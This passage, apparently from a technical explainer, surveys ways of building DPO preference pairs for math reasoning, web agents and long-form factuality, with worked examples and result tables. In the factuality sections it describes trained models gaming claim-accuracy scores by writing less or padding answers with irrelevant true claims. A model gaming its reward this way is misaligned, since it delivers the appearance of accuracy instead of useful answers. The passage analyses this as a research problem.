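*Phi-4 Technical Report* compares these pairs with about 850,000 whole-response pairs. Accuracy on MATH was 77.1% before preference training, 80.5% after training on the single-token pairs and 77.6% after training on the whole-response pairs. On ArenaHard, a chat benchmark that GPT-4 judges, training on the whole-response pairs gave the higher score, 69.8 against 66.5. GPT-4o had labelled the whole responses for accuracy, style and detail, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of pair length.

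*GPO* (2025) connects pairs of this kind to reinforcement learning. The advantage of a step is the expected reward after it minus the expected reward before it. With a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, this is the change in the pass rate. If the preferences between next steps follow their advantages, the best policy for the step-level DPO loss is also best for an objective that raises each step's log-probability with a weight of exp(advantage / β). At β = 0.1, a step that raises the pass rate by 30 points gets a weight of about 20, and one that lowers it by 30 points gets about 0.05. The method beat ordinary DPO on all seven reported scores, by 1 to 7 points.

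Tree search is a common variant. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), it estimates a value for each step, and high-value steps are then paired with low-value ones. In one such method, MCTS-DPO, the values come from the model's evaluation of its own steps, which is weaker evidence than an answer key.

### Scoring every step

Resampling from every step of every solution takes a lot of computing time. In *Full-Step-DPO*, Xu, Mao and colleagues (2025) instead train a process reward model, which predicts how good each step is. For its training data, they sample 32 solutions to each problem and label every step 1 if its solution reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise.

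Many of these labels are wrong. Ana's step 1 would get a 0 even though 4 × 3 is 12. But the same step also appears in correct solutions, where it gets a 1, so the process reward model should learn roughly how often solutions with such a step succeed. Resampling to get better labels changed accuracy by only about one point.

The scores then weight the steps in the DPO update. In the chosen solution, steps with high scores count for more, and in the rejected solution, steps with low scores do:

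weight of a rejected step = exp(−γ · its score) / the sum of exp(−γ · score) over all steps

Xu, Mao and colleagues set γ to 0.5. If Ana's four steps score 0.9, 0.9, 0.2 and 0.1, their weights are 0.20, 0.20, 0.29 and 0.30, so the wrong step counts for only 1.4 times as much as a correct one. Because scores lie between 0 and 1, this ratio cannot exceed about 1.65. The method therefore still penalises correct steps, only a little less than wrong ones. A larger γ would separate them more sharply, but accuracy fell when γ was too high. The weights also sum to one, so a long solution no longer has more influence just because it has more steps, which may explain some of the benefit.

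### Planting the mistake

Developers have less need to search for a mistake if they cause it themselves. Lu, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *Step-Controlled DPO*, start with a solution that has the right final answer and cut it off after a randomly chosen step. The model then continues at a higher sampling temperature, which makes errors more frequent, until it produces a wrong answer. The temperature starts at 1.1 and rises by 0.05 with each step, up to 1.4. A sudden jump to a high temperature produced garbled text instead of bad reasoning.

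The original solution is the chosen response, and the version that went wrong is the rejected one. The checker has checked both final answers. If the opening is sound, the mistake must come after the cut, but it could be several steps later. Lu and colleagues read 369 steps from 87 correct solutions and found only two errors, so the openings are usually sound.

Xu, Yu and colleagues (2024), in *Subtle Errors in Reasoning*, control the position of the error more tightly. They ask the model to introduce a small error into one step of a correct solution by replacing a number, swapping two terms or deleting one. An edit changes around ten tokens, and a filter discards pairs that differ too much. They train on these edited pairs together with pairs of whole solutions, and add an NLL term because training on near-identical pairs can easily make the correct version less probable.

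Here the location of the edit is certain, but nobody checks that the edited step is wrong. Xu, Yu and colleagues argue that almost any change to a calculation breaks it. Swapping terms in a sum is an exception. "10 + 12 = 22" is as correct as "12 + 10 = 22", and a pair built from the two would teach the model to avoid a correct step.

### Do planted errors resemble real ones?

A planted error is most useful if the model might have made it without being asked. To find out which errors are common, Xu, Yu and colleagues had GPT-4o classify the first mistake in each wrong solution to MATH problems. They checked 50 of its classifications by hand and agreed with 46.

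About 75% of Qwen2-7B's mistakes belonged to one of the five types that the researchers planted, such as miscalculations and wrong substitutions. The share was 71% for Llama-3.1-8B and 66% for Ministral-8B. These figures make the method look somewhat better than it is, because the list of types came from mistakes the models had made. On SVAMP, a set of simpler word problems, the share for Qwen2-7B was 59%.

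A better test is to compare training on planted errors with training on natural ones, and the results were nearly equal. Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 58.1% on MATH after training on edited pairs alone and 58.2% after training on sampled pairs of whole solutions alone. On GSM8K, the scores were 88.0% and 88.3%. Both sets had one pair per problem, so the comparison is fair.

But close resemblance may not be the reason they work. A prompt that asked for an error without naming a type did almost as well as the designed prompts (59.7% accuracy against 59.9%, both with whole-solution pairs included). When most of the edits were calculation errors, the most common mistake, accuracy was 59.0%, below the 59.9% for a random mixture.

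Training on planted slips helps less with failures of understanding. After this training, Qwen2-7B made fewer substitution errors and left out fewer terms, which standard DPO had not achieved. Other mistakes, mainly misread problems and misunderstood concepts, became more frequent under both methods. On AIME 2024, a hard competition, the 72-billion-parameter version solved 4 of 30 problems both before and after training.

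There is less evidence about the high-temperature errors in *Step-Controlled DPO*. A direct test of either method would measure how likely the model is to make each planted error when it solves the problem normally. If the model would almost never make a given error, making that error even less likely can't help much.

### The gain over whole-response pairs

In each pair of scores below, the first is for DPO on whole responses and the second is for the step-level method.

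| Method | Starting model | Training data | GSM8K (%) | MATH (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step-DPO | DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT (7B) | 10,000 pairs | 87.3 → 86.6 | 51.7 → 52.9 |
| Full-Step-DPO | DeepSeekMath-Base-SFT (7B) | up to 16 pairs per problem | 87.3 → 87.9 | 51.7 → 53.2 |
| MDPO | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | 30,000 pairs | 81.9 → 83.4 | 54.6 → 56.5 |
| Step-Controlled DPO | Mistral-7B, fine-tuned on math | about 30,000 pairs | 79.0 → 80.1 | 45.7 → 47.7 |
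| Error-injected self-editing | Qwen2-7B-Instruct | about 4,500 pairs | 88.3 → 88.4 | 58.2 → 59.9 |
| Error-injected self-editing | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | about 5,500 pairs | 92.5 → 93.0 | 75.0 → 75.1 |

Most of the gains are between 0 and 2 points. Differences in evaluation set-up can change scores by more than that. Before any preference training, Qwen2-7B-Instruct scored 81.7% on GSM8K in Lin's experiments and 85.4% in experiments by Xu, Yu and colleagues.

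*Full-Step-DPO* also reports some very large gains over whole-response DPO, which the table leaves out because that baseline had failed. DPO cut Qwen2-7B-SFT's accuracy on MATH from 53.9% to 20.0%, while Full-Step-DPO raised it to 55.4%, which is 35 points above DPO but only 1.5 points above the model without preference training. Xu, Mao and colleagues also got smaller gains from Step-DPO than its developers had reported. Across four models, its effect on MATH accuracy ranged from a loss of 0.8 points to a gain of 1.2.

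Locating the step accounts for only part of the remaining gains. Lin also switched to a loss without a reference model. With that loss, whole-solution pairs alone reached 82.5% on GSM8K, so the finer pairs account for 0.9 of the 1.5 points. Lin's pairs of corrected calculations had a larger effect on GSM-HARD, a version of GSM8K with more difficult numbers, where training on them gave 45.5%, against 42.6% for DPO. But Lin had also added training problems with harder numbers, which may have helped as much as the pairing.

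The combined training set for self-editing had twice as many pairs as the whole-solution baseline. Supervised fine-tuning on the correct solutions alone reached 59.1% on MATH, higher than whole-response DPO and only 0.8 points below self-editing. But supervised fine-tuning harmed other skills, lowering accuracy on HumanEval from 43.9% to 31.1%, while self-editing raised it to 47.5%.

*Step-Controlled DPO* has the most careful comparison, because Lu and colleagues gave the baseline about the same number of pairs. Their method beat the baseline on all three 7-billion-parameter models, but for one of them the gain was just 0.3 points on both GSM8K and MATH. On a 20-billion-parameter model, the gains were 0.3 points on GSM8K and 0.6 on MATH. Step-level pairs seem to help a little, and less when the starting model is already strong.

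### Two actions on the same web page

The same problem arises with AI agents that operate a web browser. A failed attempt may contain many sensible actions and one bad one. *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026) describes how to build pairs from single actions, using logs of past attempts.

A program called a guardrail marks each of the agent's actions as a pass or a fail. The log also records the page's address, a hash (a short code computed from the page's contents) and the agent's goal. A script groups the actions that match on all three. Within each group, it pairs every action that passed with every action that failed.

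For example, suppose two attempts reach the same form, and the goal calls for high priority. One sets the priority field to High and the other to Low. The prompt contains the screenshot, the page's structure and the goal, and the pair isolates that one choice.

This needs no resampling, but two attempts have to reach exactly the same page, and even a clock on the page could change the hash. Two attempts can also reach the same page with different histories, so an action that is right for one may be wrong for the other. The label depends on the guardrail, which judges the action when it is taken, not by whether it led to success.

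Verma reports that pairing whole attempts instead lowers the success rate by about 6.5%. That figure comes from work on another method, TGPO, and Verma gives no comparison for the web agent. CausalFlow, another method covered in *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models*, intervenes on individual steps to look for the action that caused a failure. It then pairs the wrong step with a correction that it has validated.

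## How are pairs built for text that contains many facts?

A biography or a medical answer may contain twenty factual statements, some right and some wrong, and no answer key covers the whole text. Developers therefore break the text into individual claims and check each one.

### From claims to a score

A language model first splits each response into claims. A fact-checking model then compares each claim with a reference and labels it supported or unsupported. The share of supported claims is the response's score, and the higher-scoring response becomes the chosen response in the pair.

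Suppose a model writes two short biographies of Marie Curie.

- Biography A: "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw in 1867. She discovered polonium and radium, and won Nobel Prizes in 1903 and 1912."
- Biography B: "Marie Curie was born in Paris in 1867. She discovered radium and won a Nobel Prize in 1903."

Biography A makes six claims and gets the year of Curie's second Nobel Prize wrong (it was 1911), so it scores 5/6, or 83%. Biography B makes four claims and gets her birthplace wrong, so it scores 3/4, or 75%. Biography A is the chosen response because its score is higher.

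The score depends partly on how the first model splits the text. If it treats "discovered polonium and radium" as a single claim, Biography A scores 4/5, or 80%.

Even with perfect fact-checking, DPO on this pair favours the wrong date in Biography A and penalises three correct claims in Biography B.

### Biographies and medical answers

Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023) used this pipeline in *Fine-tuning Language Models for Factuality* to avoid the cost of human fact-checking. In earlier work, professional fact-checkers took about nine minutes per biography, and annotating 505 biographies cost about $2,000.

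For the automatic version, they used FActScore, a tool that extracts claims with GPT-3.5 and checks them against Wikipedia with a smaller model. They built two datasets from responses by Llama-1-7B. One had ten biographies of each of 355 well-known people, 296 of whom were used for training. The other covered 200 medical conditions, 150 of them for training, with six questions about each condition and six answers to each question.

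They paired every response with every other response to the same prompt and dropped ties. Each of the 296 people has ten biographies, which make 45 pairs, for a total of up to 13,320. Each of the 900 medical training questions has six answers, which make 15 pairs, for a total of up to 13,500.

The models were first trained on all the sampled responses, then on the pairs with DPO. The table shows the average number of claims per response for the 7-billion-parameter Llama-2. Llama-2-chat is Meta's own version, trained on human preferences.

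| Model | Biographies: right / wrong claims | Share right | Medical: right / wrong claims | Share right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-chat | 19.0 / 6.4 | 74.8% | 9.6 / 5.5 | 63.6% |
| Supervised fine-tuning only | 12.2 / 5.2 | 70.1% | 11.8 / 6.8 | 63.5% |
| DPO, Wikipedia-based score | 17.1 / 2.0 | 89.5% | 12.5 / 3.5 | 78.3% |
| DPO, reference-free score | 11.3 / 2.1 | 84.6% | 11.4 / 4.8 | 70.4% |

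With the Wikipedia-based score, the error rate on biographies was 10.5%, which is 58% lower than Llama-2-chat's 25.2%. On medical questions it was 21.7%, which is 40% lower than Llama-2-chat's 36.4%.

These comparisons are between a model trained for a narrow task and a general assistant. When Tian and colleagues applied DPO to Llama-2-chat itself, its error rate fell by a third on biographies and by 13% on medical questions.

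FActScore supplied both the training labels and the test results, so the model might have learned to exploit FActScore's mistakes. To test this, the researchers paid people to check responses from the Llama-1 version against Wikipedia. These checks showed accuracy rising from 58% to 85% on biographies and from 66% to 84% on medical questions. The improvement was therefore real, insofar as Wikipedia is reliable. The model's sentences also became simpler and less conversational, and one biography gave its facts out of chronological order.

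### Missing and outdated references

A true claim that the reference doesn't mention usually counts as unsupported. A biography with an accurate but obscure detail can then be ranked below one that repeats familiar facts, and the model learns to stick to facts the reference covers. Tian and colleagues chose only people and conditions with their own Wikipedia pages, which limits this problem but leaves obscure subjects untested.

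An outdated reference can reverse a label. A 2017 copy of Wikipedia would support "Jacob Zuma" as the South African president and contradict "Cyril Ramaphosa", who took office in 2018. Searching the live web reduces this risk, but the same pair may then get a different label next year.

The last row of the table comes from a score that needs no reference. It relies on the tendency of language models to answer more consistently when they are right:

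1. GPT-3.5 turns each claim into a question.
2. Llama-1-7B answers the question 20 times.
3. A script groups the answers that match.
4. The share of answers in the largest group is the claim's score, and the average over all claims is the response's score.

The question has to be precise. "What does Yo-Yo Ma play?" might get "cello" half the time and "basketball" the other half, which would make the model look unsure of the instrument. Asking "What instrument does Yo-Yo Ma play?" avoids this.

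A claim can also score high when most answers contradict it, because the score uses the size of the largest group even if that group doesn't contain the claim. Biography A claims that Curie won a second Nobel Prize in 1912. If 17 of 20 answers give 1911 and two give 1912, the claim scores 17/20, or 0.85. The score measures how consistently the model answers the question, so it rewards writing about familiar subjects more directly than it rewards getting each detail right.

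It also fails when the model is consistently wrong. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) took wrong answers to trivia and science questions and sampled 15 more answers to each. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 repeated it. Across models from 1 to 72 billion parameters, larger models made far fewer of the other errors, but about as many self-consistent errors or slightly more.

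They then tested a detector that measures how much sampled answers vary. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, it ranked an ordinary error as more suspicious than a correct answer 88% of the time, but did so for a self-consistent error only 46% of the time, slightly below chance. Tian and colleagues' scoring method would give a self-consistent error nearly the maximum score.

A second model can help, because different models tend to repeat different mistakes. Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent error. Agreement between two models is better evidence that a claim is true than one model repeating the same answer, though it isn't proof.

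### Separating factual prompts from the rest

A general assistant also gets requests for stories, and the share of true claims is a poor way to judge fiction. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) used Llama-2-70B to sort instructions by whether they call for a factual answer. "Please give me a brief history of coffee" calls for one, unlike a request for a story about a pig who goes to the moon.

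Lin and colleagues built ordinary preference pairs from all the instructions, using the model itself to judge how well each response followed the instruction. For the factual instructions, they added pairs in which the chosen response had the largest share of supported claims among four sampled responses and the rejected response had the smallest. They discarded a pair if the two responses differed by more than half a point on the model's five-point scale for following instructions, which left 3,315 pairs.

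| Pairs used for DPO | Supported claims in biographies | Win rate on general instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pairs only | 42.3% | 50.0% (baseline) |
| Factual pairs only | 47.1% | 40.8% |
| Both, with factual pairs for every instruction | 46.8% | 46.8% |
| Both, with factual pairs for factual instructions only | 44.9% | 51.7% |

The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4 preferred a model's answer to the baseline's. Sorting the instructions preserved helpfulness but reduced the gain in accuracy.

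The full method also changed the supervised stage, training the model on its own answers to factual instructions instead of answers written by people. Most of the improvement came from this change, which alone raised the biography score from 42.3% to 46.3%. The factual pairs then raised it to 47.9%.

Lin and colleagues used the model's own answers because of an experiment with Llama-2-7B. The model wrote biographies in which 55.4% of the claims were supported when it was given retrieved documents, compared with 39.1% without them. DPO with the document-aided biographies as chosen responses and the unaided ones as rejected responses lowered the score from 39.1% to 23.5%, while pairs drawn entirely from unaided biographies raised it to 41.6%. Lin and colleagues think the retrieved facts were new to the model, so DPO trained it to make claims about things it hadn't learned.

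Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, rebuilt FLAME with substitutes for the parts that its developers had not released. Their version scored 54.2% on biographies, above the published 47.9%, but its win rate was 37.7%, well below the published 51.2%. These results support the gain in accuracy but not the claim that it comes without a loss of helpfulness.

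### Ignoring the wrong sentences in the right response

The Curie pair rewards one mistake and penalises three correct claims. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Mask-DPO*, reduce this problem by labelling each sentence and leaving some of them out of the loss. An annotator model marks every sentence as correct or incorrect. The response with the largest share of correct sentences becomes the chosen response, and the one with the smallest share becomes the rejected response. The loss then uses only the correct sentences of the chosen response and the incorrect sentences of the rejected one:

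loss = −log σ( β · (sum of log-ratios of correct chosen sentences − sum of log-ratios of incorrect rejected sentences) )

For the Curie pair, this leaves the first sentence of each biography. The model correctly learns to prefer "born in Warsaw in 1867" to "born in Paris in 1867". Biography A's second sentence is excluded because its date is wrong, so the model learns nothing from its correct claims about polonium and radium. Labeling smaller units would keep more of the text, but the developer would have to match each claim to particular words.

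Gu and colleagues trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on 8,046 questions and tested it on questions about other topics.

| Model | Correct sentences, by the annotator | Supported claims, by FActScore |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 49.2% | 19.4% |
| DPO on whole responses | 68.4% | 23.4% |
| DPO with sentence labels | 77.5% | 25.6% |

The sentence labels added nine points when scored by the annotator, but only two when scored by FActScore. The FActScore figure is the safer estimate because the annotator had also labelled the training data.

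Covering more topics helped more than asking more questions about each one. With a third of the data, one question on each of 2,682 topics gave a score of 69.0%, while three questions on each of 894 topics gave 65.0%. The experiment also repeated the surprising result with retrieved documents. When the model wrote the chosen responses with a reference document in its prompt and the rejected ones without it, the score fell to 39.4%, below the untrained model's.

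On biographies, which were not in the training data, the share of supported claims rose from 30.3% to 39.4%. The model was more accurate partly because it said less. Wrong claims per biography fell from 31.6 to 15.2, but right claims also fell, from 16.8 to 12.2.

### How a response gains by saying less

Leaving out doubtful claims can raise a response's share of correct claims. For example, a third biography, C, contains only the sentence "Marie Curie was born in Warsaw." Its single claim is correct, so it scores 100% and beats Biography A, which has five correct claims. Training on thousands of such pairs teaches the model to write very little. *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports overly brief answers as a common failure when training rewards factual accuracy.

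Other scores take the amount of information into account. *FactCorrector* (2026) describes one called F1@K, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, which is low if either one is low. Precision is the share of claims that are supported, and recall is the number of supported claims divided by a target K, with a maximum of 1. *Think Through Uncertainty* (2026) describes a reward that gives one point for each correct claim and subtracts a fixed penalty for every claim, right or wrong. With a penalty of 0.5, adding a claim raises the expected reward only if the claim is more than 50% likely to be true.

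| Score | Biography A (5 of 6 right) | Biography B (3 of 4) | Biography C (1 of 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share supported | 0.83 | 0.75 | 1.00 |
| F1@K, with K = 6 | 0.83 | 0.60 | 0.29 |
| Correct claims minus 0.5 per claim | 2.0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |

Both alternatives rank Biography A first and Biography C last. Each requires the developer to decide how much detail is worth having, by choosing either K or the cost. No single value suits every question, because the right amount of detail varies.

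In *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to reason before answering factual questions, and its responses became shorter. They used VeriScore, which extracts only verifiable claims and checks them with Google Search. In the supervised stage, they trained the model on whichever of ten sampled responses had the largest share of supported claims. The share of supported claims in the model's responses rose from 45.0% to 55.9%, but the number per response fell from 23.5 to 17.5.

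For the DPO stage, they therefore matched the pairs for length. From ten responses to each prompt, they chose the pair with the largest difference in the share of supported claims, subject to two conditions. The difference had to exceed 10 percentage points, and the lengths had to satisfy

| 1 − (chosen length / rejected length) | ≤ 0.1

If the rejected response has 400 words, the chosen one must have between 360 and 440. Prompts without a suitable pair were dropped, which left about 3,700 pairs. After training on these pairs, 67.8% of claims were supported, and the number of supported claims rose to 25.7.

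However, the answers had become less useful. In comparisons judged by GPT-4o, they beat the untrained model's answers only 37.8% of the time. Matching the lengths had kept the answers from getting shorter, but the pairs didn't reflect whether the facts answered the question.

In an early experiment, the team saw an extreme case of the same problem. When asked who Leon Wildes was, a model replied that he was an immigration attorney, added that it had few details about his work, and then gave many correct facts about immigration law.

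Chen and colleagues then trained the model with GRPO, using a reward with three parts:

reward = F / (T + 1) + λ · log(1 + F) + μ · (1 if an AI judge prefers the answer to the untrained model's, otherwise 0)

F is the number of supported claims and T is the total number of claims. The three terms reward accuracy, detail and relevance. The researchers compared several settings of λ and μ.

| Training | Share supported | Supported claims | Win rate against the untrained model |
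|---|---|---|---|
| None | 45.0% | 23.5 | 50.0% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 55.9% | 17.5 | 51.0% |
| DPO on length-matched pairs | 67.8% | 25.7 | 37.8% |
| GRPO, accuracy only | 69.7% | 30.0 | 43.5% |
| GRPO, accuracy and detail | 74.5% | 38.3 | 36.9% |
| GRPO, accuracy and relevance | 68.1% | 29.0 | 54.4% |

The version that rewards only accuracy did not shorten its answers, probably because of the 1 in the denominator of the first term. That 1 gives Biography C a reward of 1/2 and Biography A a reward of 5/7, so a single safe claim no longer scores highest. The model instead raised its score by adding true statements that had little to do with the question, and rewarding detail made this worse. Only the relevance term brought the win rate above 50%.

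The last row looks much better than the DPO row, but this doesn't prove that GRPO is the better method, because the DPO pairs were never filtered for relevance. *FLAME*, by contrast, discarded pairs whose two responses differed too much in how well they followed the instruction.

Amatya and colleagues compared this method, FLAME and three others on the same starting model, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Only two results, both long-form, were significantly better than the starting model's. The team ran only a tenth of the published training for the method in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, so the full version might do better.

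Their criticism of the scores applies more widely. Leaving out irrelevant claims lowered the share of supported claims by 4 to 15 points for every method that gave long answers. Changing the evidence source, the target K or the AI judge affected the results more than any training method did. Small differences in these scores therefore mean little unless the whole evaluation stays the same.

### Useful pairs from a noisy checker

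Sometimes the reference is a fixed set of documents. For example, a hospital summary should contain only what the patient's records support. In *Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation*, Liu, Ni and colleagues (2026) built pairs of such summaries with a method called VERI-DPO.

Their checker, an 8-billion-parameter medical model, gives each claim one of three labels. "Supported" means the records establish the claim, "Not Supported" means they contradict it, and "Not Addressed" means they do neither. The last label separates claims that lack evidence from demonstrated errors.

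The checker is poor at finding individual errors. Even its high-confidence "Not Supported" labels were right only about 29% of the time, and they caught just 18% of the real errors. But only about 8% of all claims were errors, so a flagged claim was still 3.6 times as likely as an average one to be wrong. A single flag is weak evidence of an error, but a summary with five flags is probably worse than one with none.

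Liu and colleagues generated eight summaries for each of 2,160 prompts and scored each summary as a whole. A supported claim adds 1 point, a contradicted claim subtracts 3 and an unaddressed claim subtracts 0.5. The summary also earns 0.25 points per claim for up to 12 claims, and loses points for repetition and for text about the summary itself. A pair had to meet four conditions:

- The chosen summary scores at least 2 points more than the rejected one.
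- The two summaries differ by no more than six claims.
- The chosen summary has at most two claims labelled "Not Supported", and at most one of these labels is high-confidence.
- The rejected summary has at least one high-confidence "Not Supported" label.

This produced 1,513 pairs. On average, the checker found 0.5 contradicted claims in the chosen summary and 4.8 in the rejected one. The difference is large enough that it would remain even if the checker made many individual mistakes.

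After DPO, the rate of contradicted claims fell from 10.7% to 1.9% according to the same checker, and from 11.6% to 6.4% according to GPT-4o. The number of supported claims went up by both measures, so the model had not simply written less. Two researchers who didn't know which model had written which summary preferred the new one for accuracy in 56 of 100 assessments and the old one in 18. On 1,000 patients from a second dataset, the rate according to GPT-4o fell only from 11.2% to 10.2%, with almost no change in the number of claims.

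Without the controls on coverage and repetition, the chosen summaries had 1.6 fewer claims on average than the rejected ones. The resulting model scored almost as well on the original checker, with 1.6% of its claims contradicted, compared with 1.3% with the controls. GPT-4o's evaluation showed a larger difference, 8.6% compared with 7.4%, along with fewer supported claims and about five times as much repetition.

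### Combining several imperfect metrics

Another way to handle an unreliable checker is to add a second one. Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026), in *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, scored one-sentence summaries of news articles and Reddit posts with two metrics that take little compute. One compares the meaning of the summary with that of the source, and the other estimates whether the source implies the summary. Because the two scales aren't comparable, they used the scores only to rank the summaries in each pair, and kept a pair for training only if both metrics ranked the same summary higher. The metrics disagreed on 27% to 37% of pairs.

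They also made the two summaries similar in wording, for example by taking the model's two most probable outputs, so that the model would have fewer differences of style to learn by accident. On news articles, the average score for BART, an older summarisation model, rose from 61.9 to 86.6 on AlignScore, a separate factuality metric. When one of the two summaries came from random sampling, which made them much less alike, the score reached only 72.0.

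Newer models gained far less. Llama-3.2-3B, for example, went from 86.1 to 88.7 on the same articles. Discarding pairs on which the metrics disagreed improved the score in 11 of 16 comparisons, but it cannot remove a bias that both metrics share.

Here too, the summaries lost detail. ChatGPT preferred the summaries from before this training in seven of eight comparisons, mainly because they contained more information. Ye and colleagues describe some of the lost details as unnecessary, but their agreement rule doesn't control for coverage as VERI-DPO does.

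### Training the fact-checker itself

Preference pairs can also improve the checker. *EAVer* (Zheng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tested existing fact-checking systems on a human-labelled benchmark and found that they accept many false or unverified claims. FActScore accepted 47% of the unsupported claims and VeriScore 50%.

A checker that misses some errors can still rank responses correctly if it misses them at random. If 40% of one response's claims are wrong and 20% of another's are, a checker that misses half of the errors will find error rates of 20% and 10%, so the order stays the same. Missing the most plausible errors is a greater danger, because training then leaves those errors in place.

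EAVer is a single model that extracts the claims, groups those about the same person or event, searches when it is unsure, writes notes on the evidence and gives a verdict on each claim. Its training began with 1,447 demonstrations that Claude Opus 4.8 wrote with access to the correct labels.

Zheng and colleagues then looked for responses in which the model had found enough evidence but reached a wrong verdict, and used these as the rejected responses. To make each chosen response, they copied the entire record, including the searches and notes, and changed only the wrong verdicts. If the notes show that Curie won her second Nobel Prize in 1911, the rejected response might label the claim that she won it in 1912 as supported, and the chosen response would label it unsupported.

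The loss covers only the words that state the verdicts, so training cannot favor a particular style of searching or note-taking. Of the 794 pairs, 405 correct a false "supported" and 389 correct a false "unsupported". Without this balance, the model could lower the loss by rejecting every claim.

Most of the improvement came from the demonstrations. On an automated benchmark, the version based on Qwen2.5-7B originally accepted 96.7% of unsupported claims. It accepted 38.5% after the demonstrations and 34.2% after DPO on the pairs. Its average F1 score for supported and unsupported claims rose slightly during DPO, from 71.8 to 72.3, so the model had not become stricter at the expense of supported claims.

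## What happens when the preferred response is a fact-checker's own explanation?

When a preference pair contains a fact-checker's explanation and a model's own attempt, the fact-checker's text is labeled as preferred because of who wrote it, and no person or program compares the two.

### 10,000 Hindi news stories

Bansal, Kumar and colleagues (2025), in *From Fragments to Facts*, built such pairs for Hindi, which has over 600 million speakers but few automated fact-checking tools. Their system, DeFactoX, trains a model to predict whether a news story is real or fake and explain why. They took the 5,000 most recent articles about real news and the 5,000 most recent about fake news from Indian fact-checking sites such as Vishvas News and Aaj Tak.

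The first paragraph of each article reports the story without a verdict, and it serves as the prompt. The responses come from several sources:

- For a fake story, the chosen response is the fact-checkers' explanation.
- For a real story, the site usually just reports the facts. GPT-4o-mini therefore rewrote the text to state that the news is true, "multiple times if possible". One rewrite includes the sentence "This news is completely true."
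- For every story, GPT-4o-mini, Mistral-7B and Gemini 1.5 Flash each wrote a verdict and an explanation. All three are rejected responses, even if the verdict is right.

This gives three pairs per story, or 30,000 in all. In one story, a viral clip shows the Indian politician Rahul Gandhi defining satyagraha, Mahatma Gandhi's form of non-violent resistance, as never leaving the path of power. Someone had cut the clip just before he corrected himself. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini judged the story authentic. Mistral correctly called it fake, but gave a bad reason, its "simple and clear" style. None of the three models mentioned the cut.

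Bansal and colleagues read 1,500 of the models' rejected explanations and found that they often focused on unusual words or tone, covered only one aspect of the story and lacked depth. These faults are good reasons to expect the fact-checkers' text to be better, but an explanation with all of them can still be true.

### From easy pairs to hard ones

Training runs in three stages, each using one of the three rejected explanations. A score decides the order:

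score = ( BERTScore + 3 × (ROUGE-L + METEOR) ) / 4

All three metrics compare an explanation with the chosen one. ROUGE-L measures the longest sequence of words that the two texts share in the same order, METEOR counts matching words, and BERTScore uses a language model to compare meanings. An explanation with a BERTScore of 0.72, a ROUGE-L of 0.20 and a METEOR of 0.24 would have a combined score of 0.51. The lowest-scoring explanation is used in the first stage because it should be the easiest to tell apart from the chosen one, and the highest-scoring explanation is used in the last.

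To set the weights, the team asked people to rank the quality of the rejected explanations for a sample of 300. The score's rank correlation with these rankings was 0.81, compared with 0.63 when the three metrics had equal weight. Resemblance to the fact-checkers' text is a reasonable guide to quality among these responses, though it would fail on an explanation that copied most of the wording but reversed the verdict.

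### The Hin-DPO loss

DeFactoX also changes the DPO loss, adding two quantities called Actuality and Finesse.

Actuality scores factual accuracy from 0 to 1. GPT-4o-mini, with access to web search, picks out up to 15 factual sentences, marks each as right or wrong, and averages the marks. This is a coarser version of scoring atomic claims. In a validation test, the scorer marked 55 of 170 false claims as right, or about a third.

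Finesse, written v, is meant to measure hallucination. It is the variance of the probabilities that the model gives to the tokens of the chosen response over five runs, averaged over the tokens. The new loss, called Hin-DPO, is

loss = −log σ( β · [ (1 + s_w) · chosen log-ratio − max(0.01, s_l) · rejected log-ratio ] / (v + ε) )

where s_w and s_l are the Actuality scores of the chosen and rejected responses, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero.

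Suppose β is 0.1 and the chosen response has an Actuality score of 0.9. We set v + ε to 1 for now to isolate the effect of Actuality. The table shows how strongly the loss initially pushes each response's log-probability up or down. It also gives the loss once the log-ratios reach +2 and −3, as in the earlier DPO example.

| Loss function | Initial push up on chosen | Initial push down on rejected | Loss at +2 and −3 |
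|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 0.050 | 0.050 | 0.47 |
| Hin-DPO, rejected Actuality 0.8 | 0.095 | 0.040 | 0.43 |
| Hin-DPO, rejected Actuality 0.2 | 0.095 | 0.010 | 0.50 |
| Hin-DPO, rejected Actuality 0 | 0.095 | 0.0005 | 0.52 |

The weight pushes a mostly accurate rejected response down 80 times as hard as one with no accurate sentences. It therefore penalizes accurate explanations most, although Bansal and colleagues describe it as a penalty on factually weak explanations that avoids punishing them too much. A weight such as 2 − s_l would fit their description better.

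A small weight on rejected responses could still be useful, because pushing them down hard can also make the chosen response less probable. But that is a reason to use a small weight for every pair, not to give the least accurate responses the smallest. The scorer's errors even help with this weighting, since a false explanation scored as true gets pushed down harder.

With these weights, the derivation of DPO also no longer holds. The constant β · log Z(x) cancels in ordinary DPO, but multiplying one reward by 1.9 and the other by 0.8 leaves 1.1 times the constant. Hin-DPO omits this remaining term, so its loss no longer follows from the Bradley-Terry model, although it may still work in practice.

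Finesse has a different problem, which is that its variance v can't get close to 1. In an earlier version of the paper, the team expected such a value to leave ordinary DPO unchanged, but the variance of numbers between 0 and 1 can't exceed 0.25. Dividing by v therefore multiplies the scaled margin by at least 4 if ε is negligible. When v is 0.25, the loss of 0.43 in the table falls to 0.08, and when v is 0.05, it is almost zero. As a result, pairs with a low v get large updates at first and soon stop contributing.

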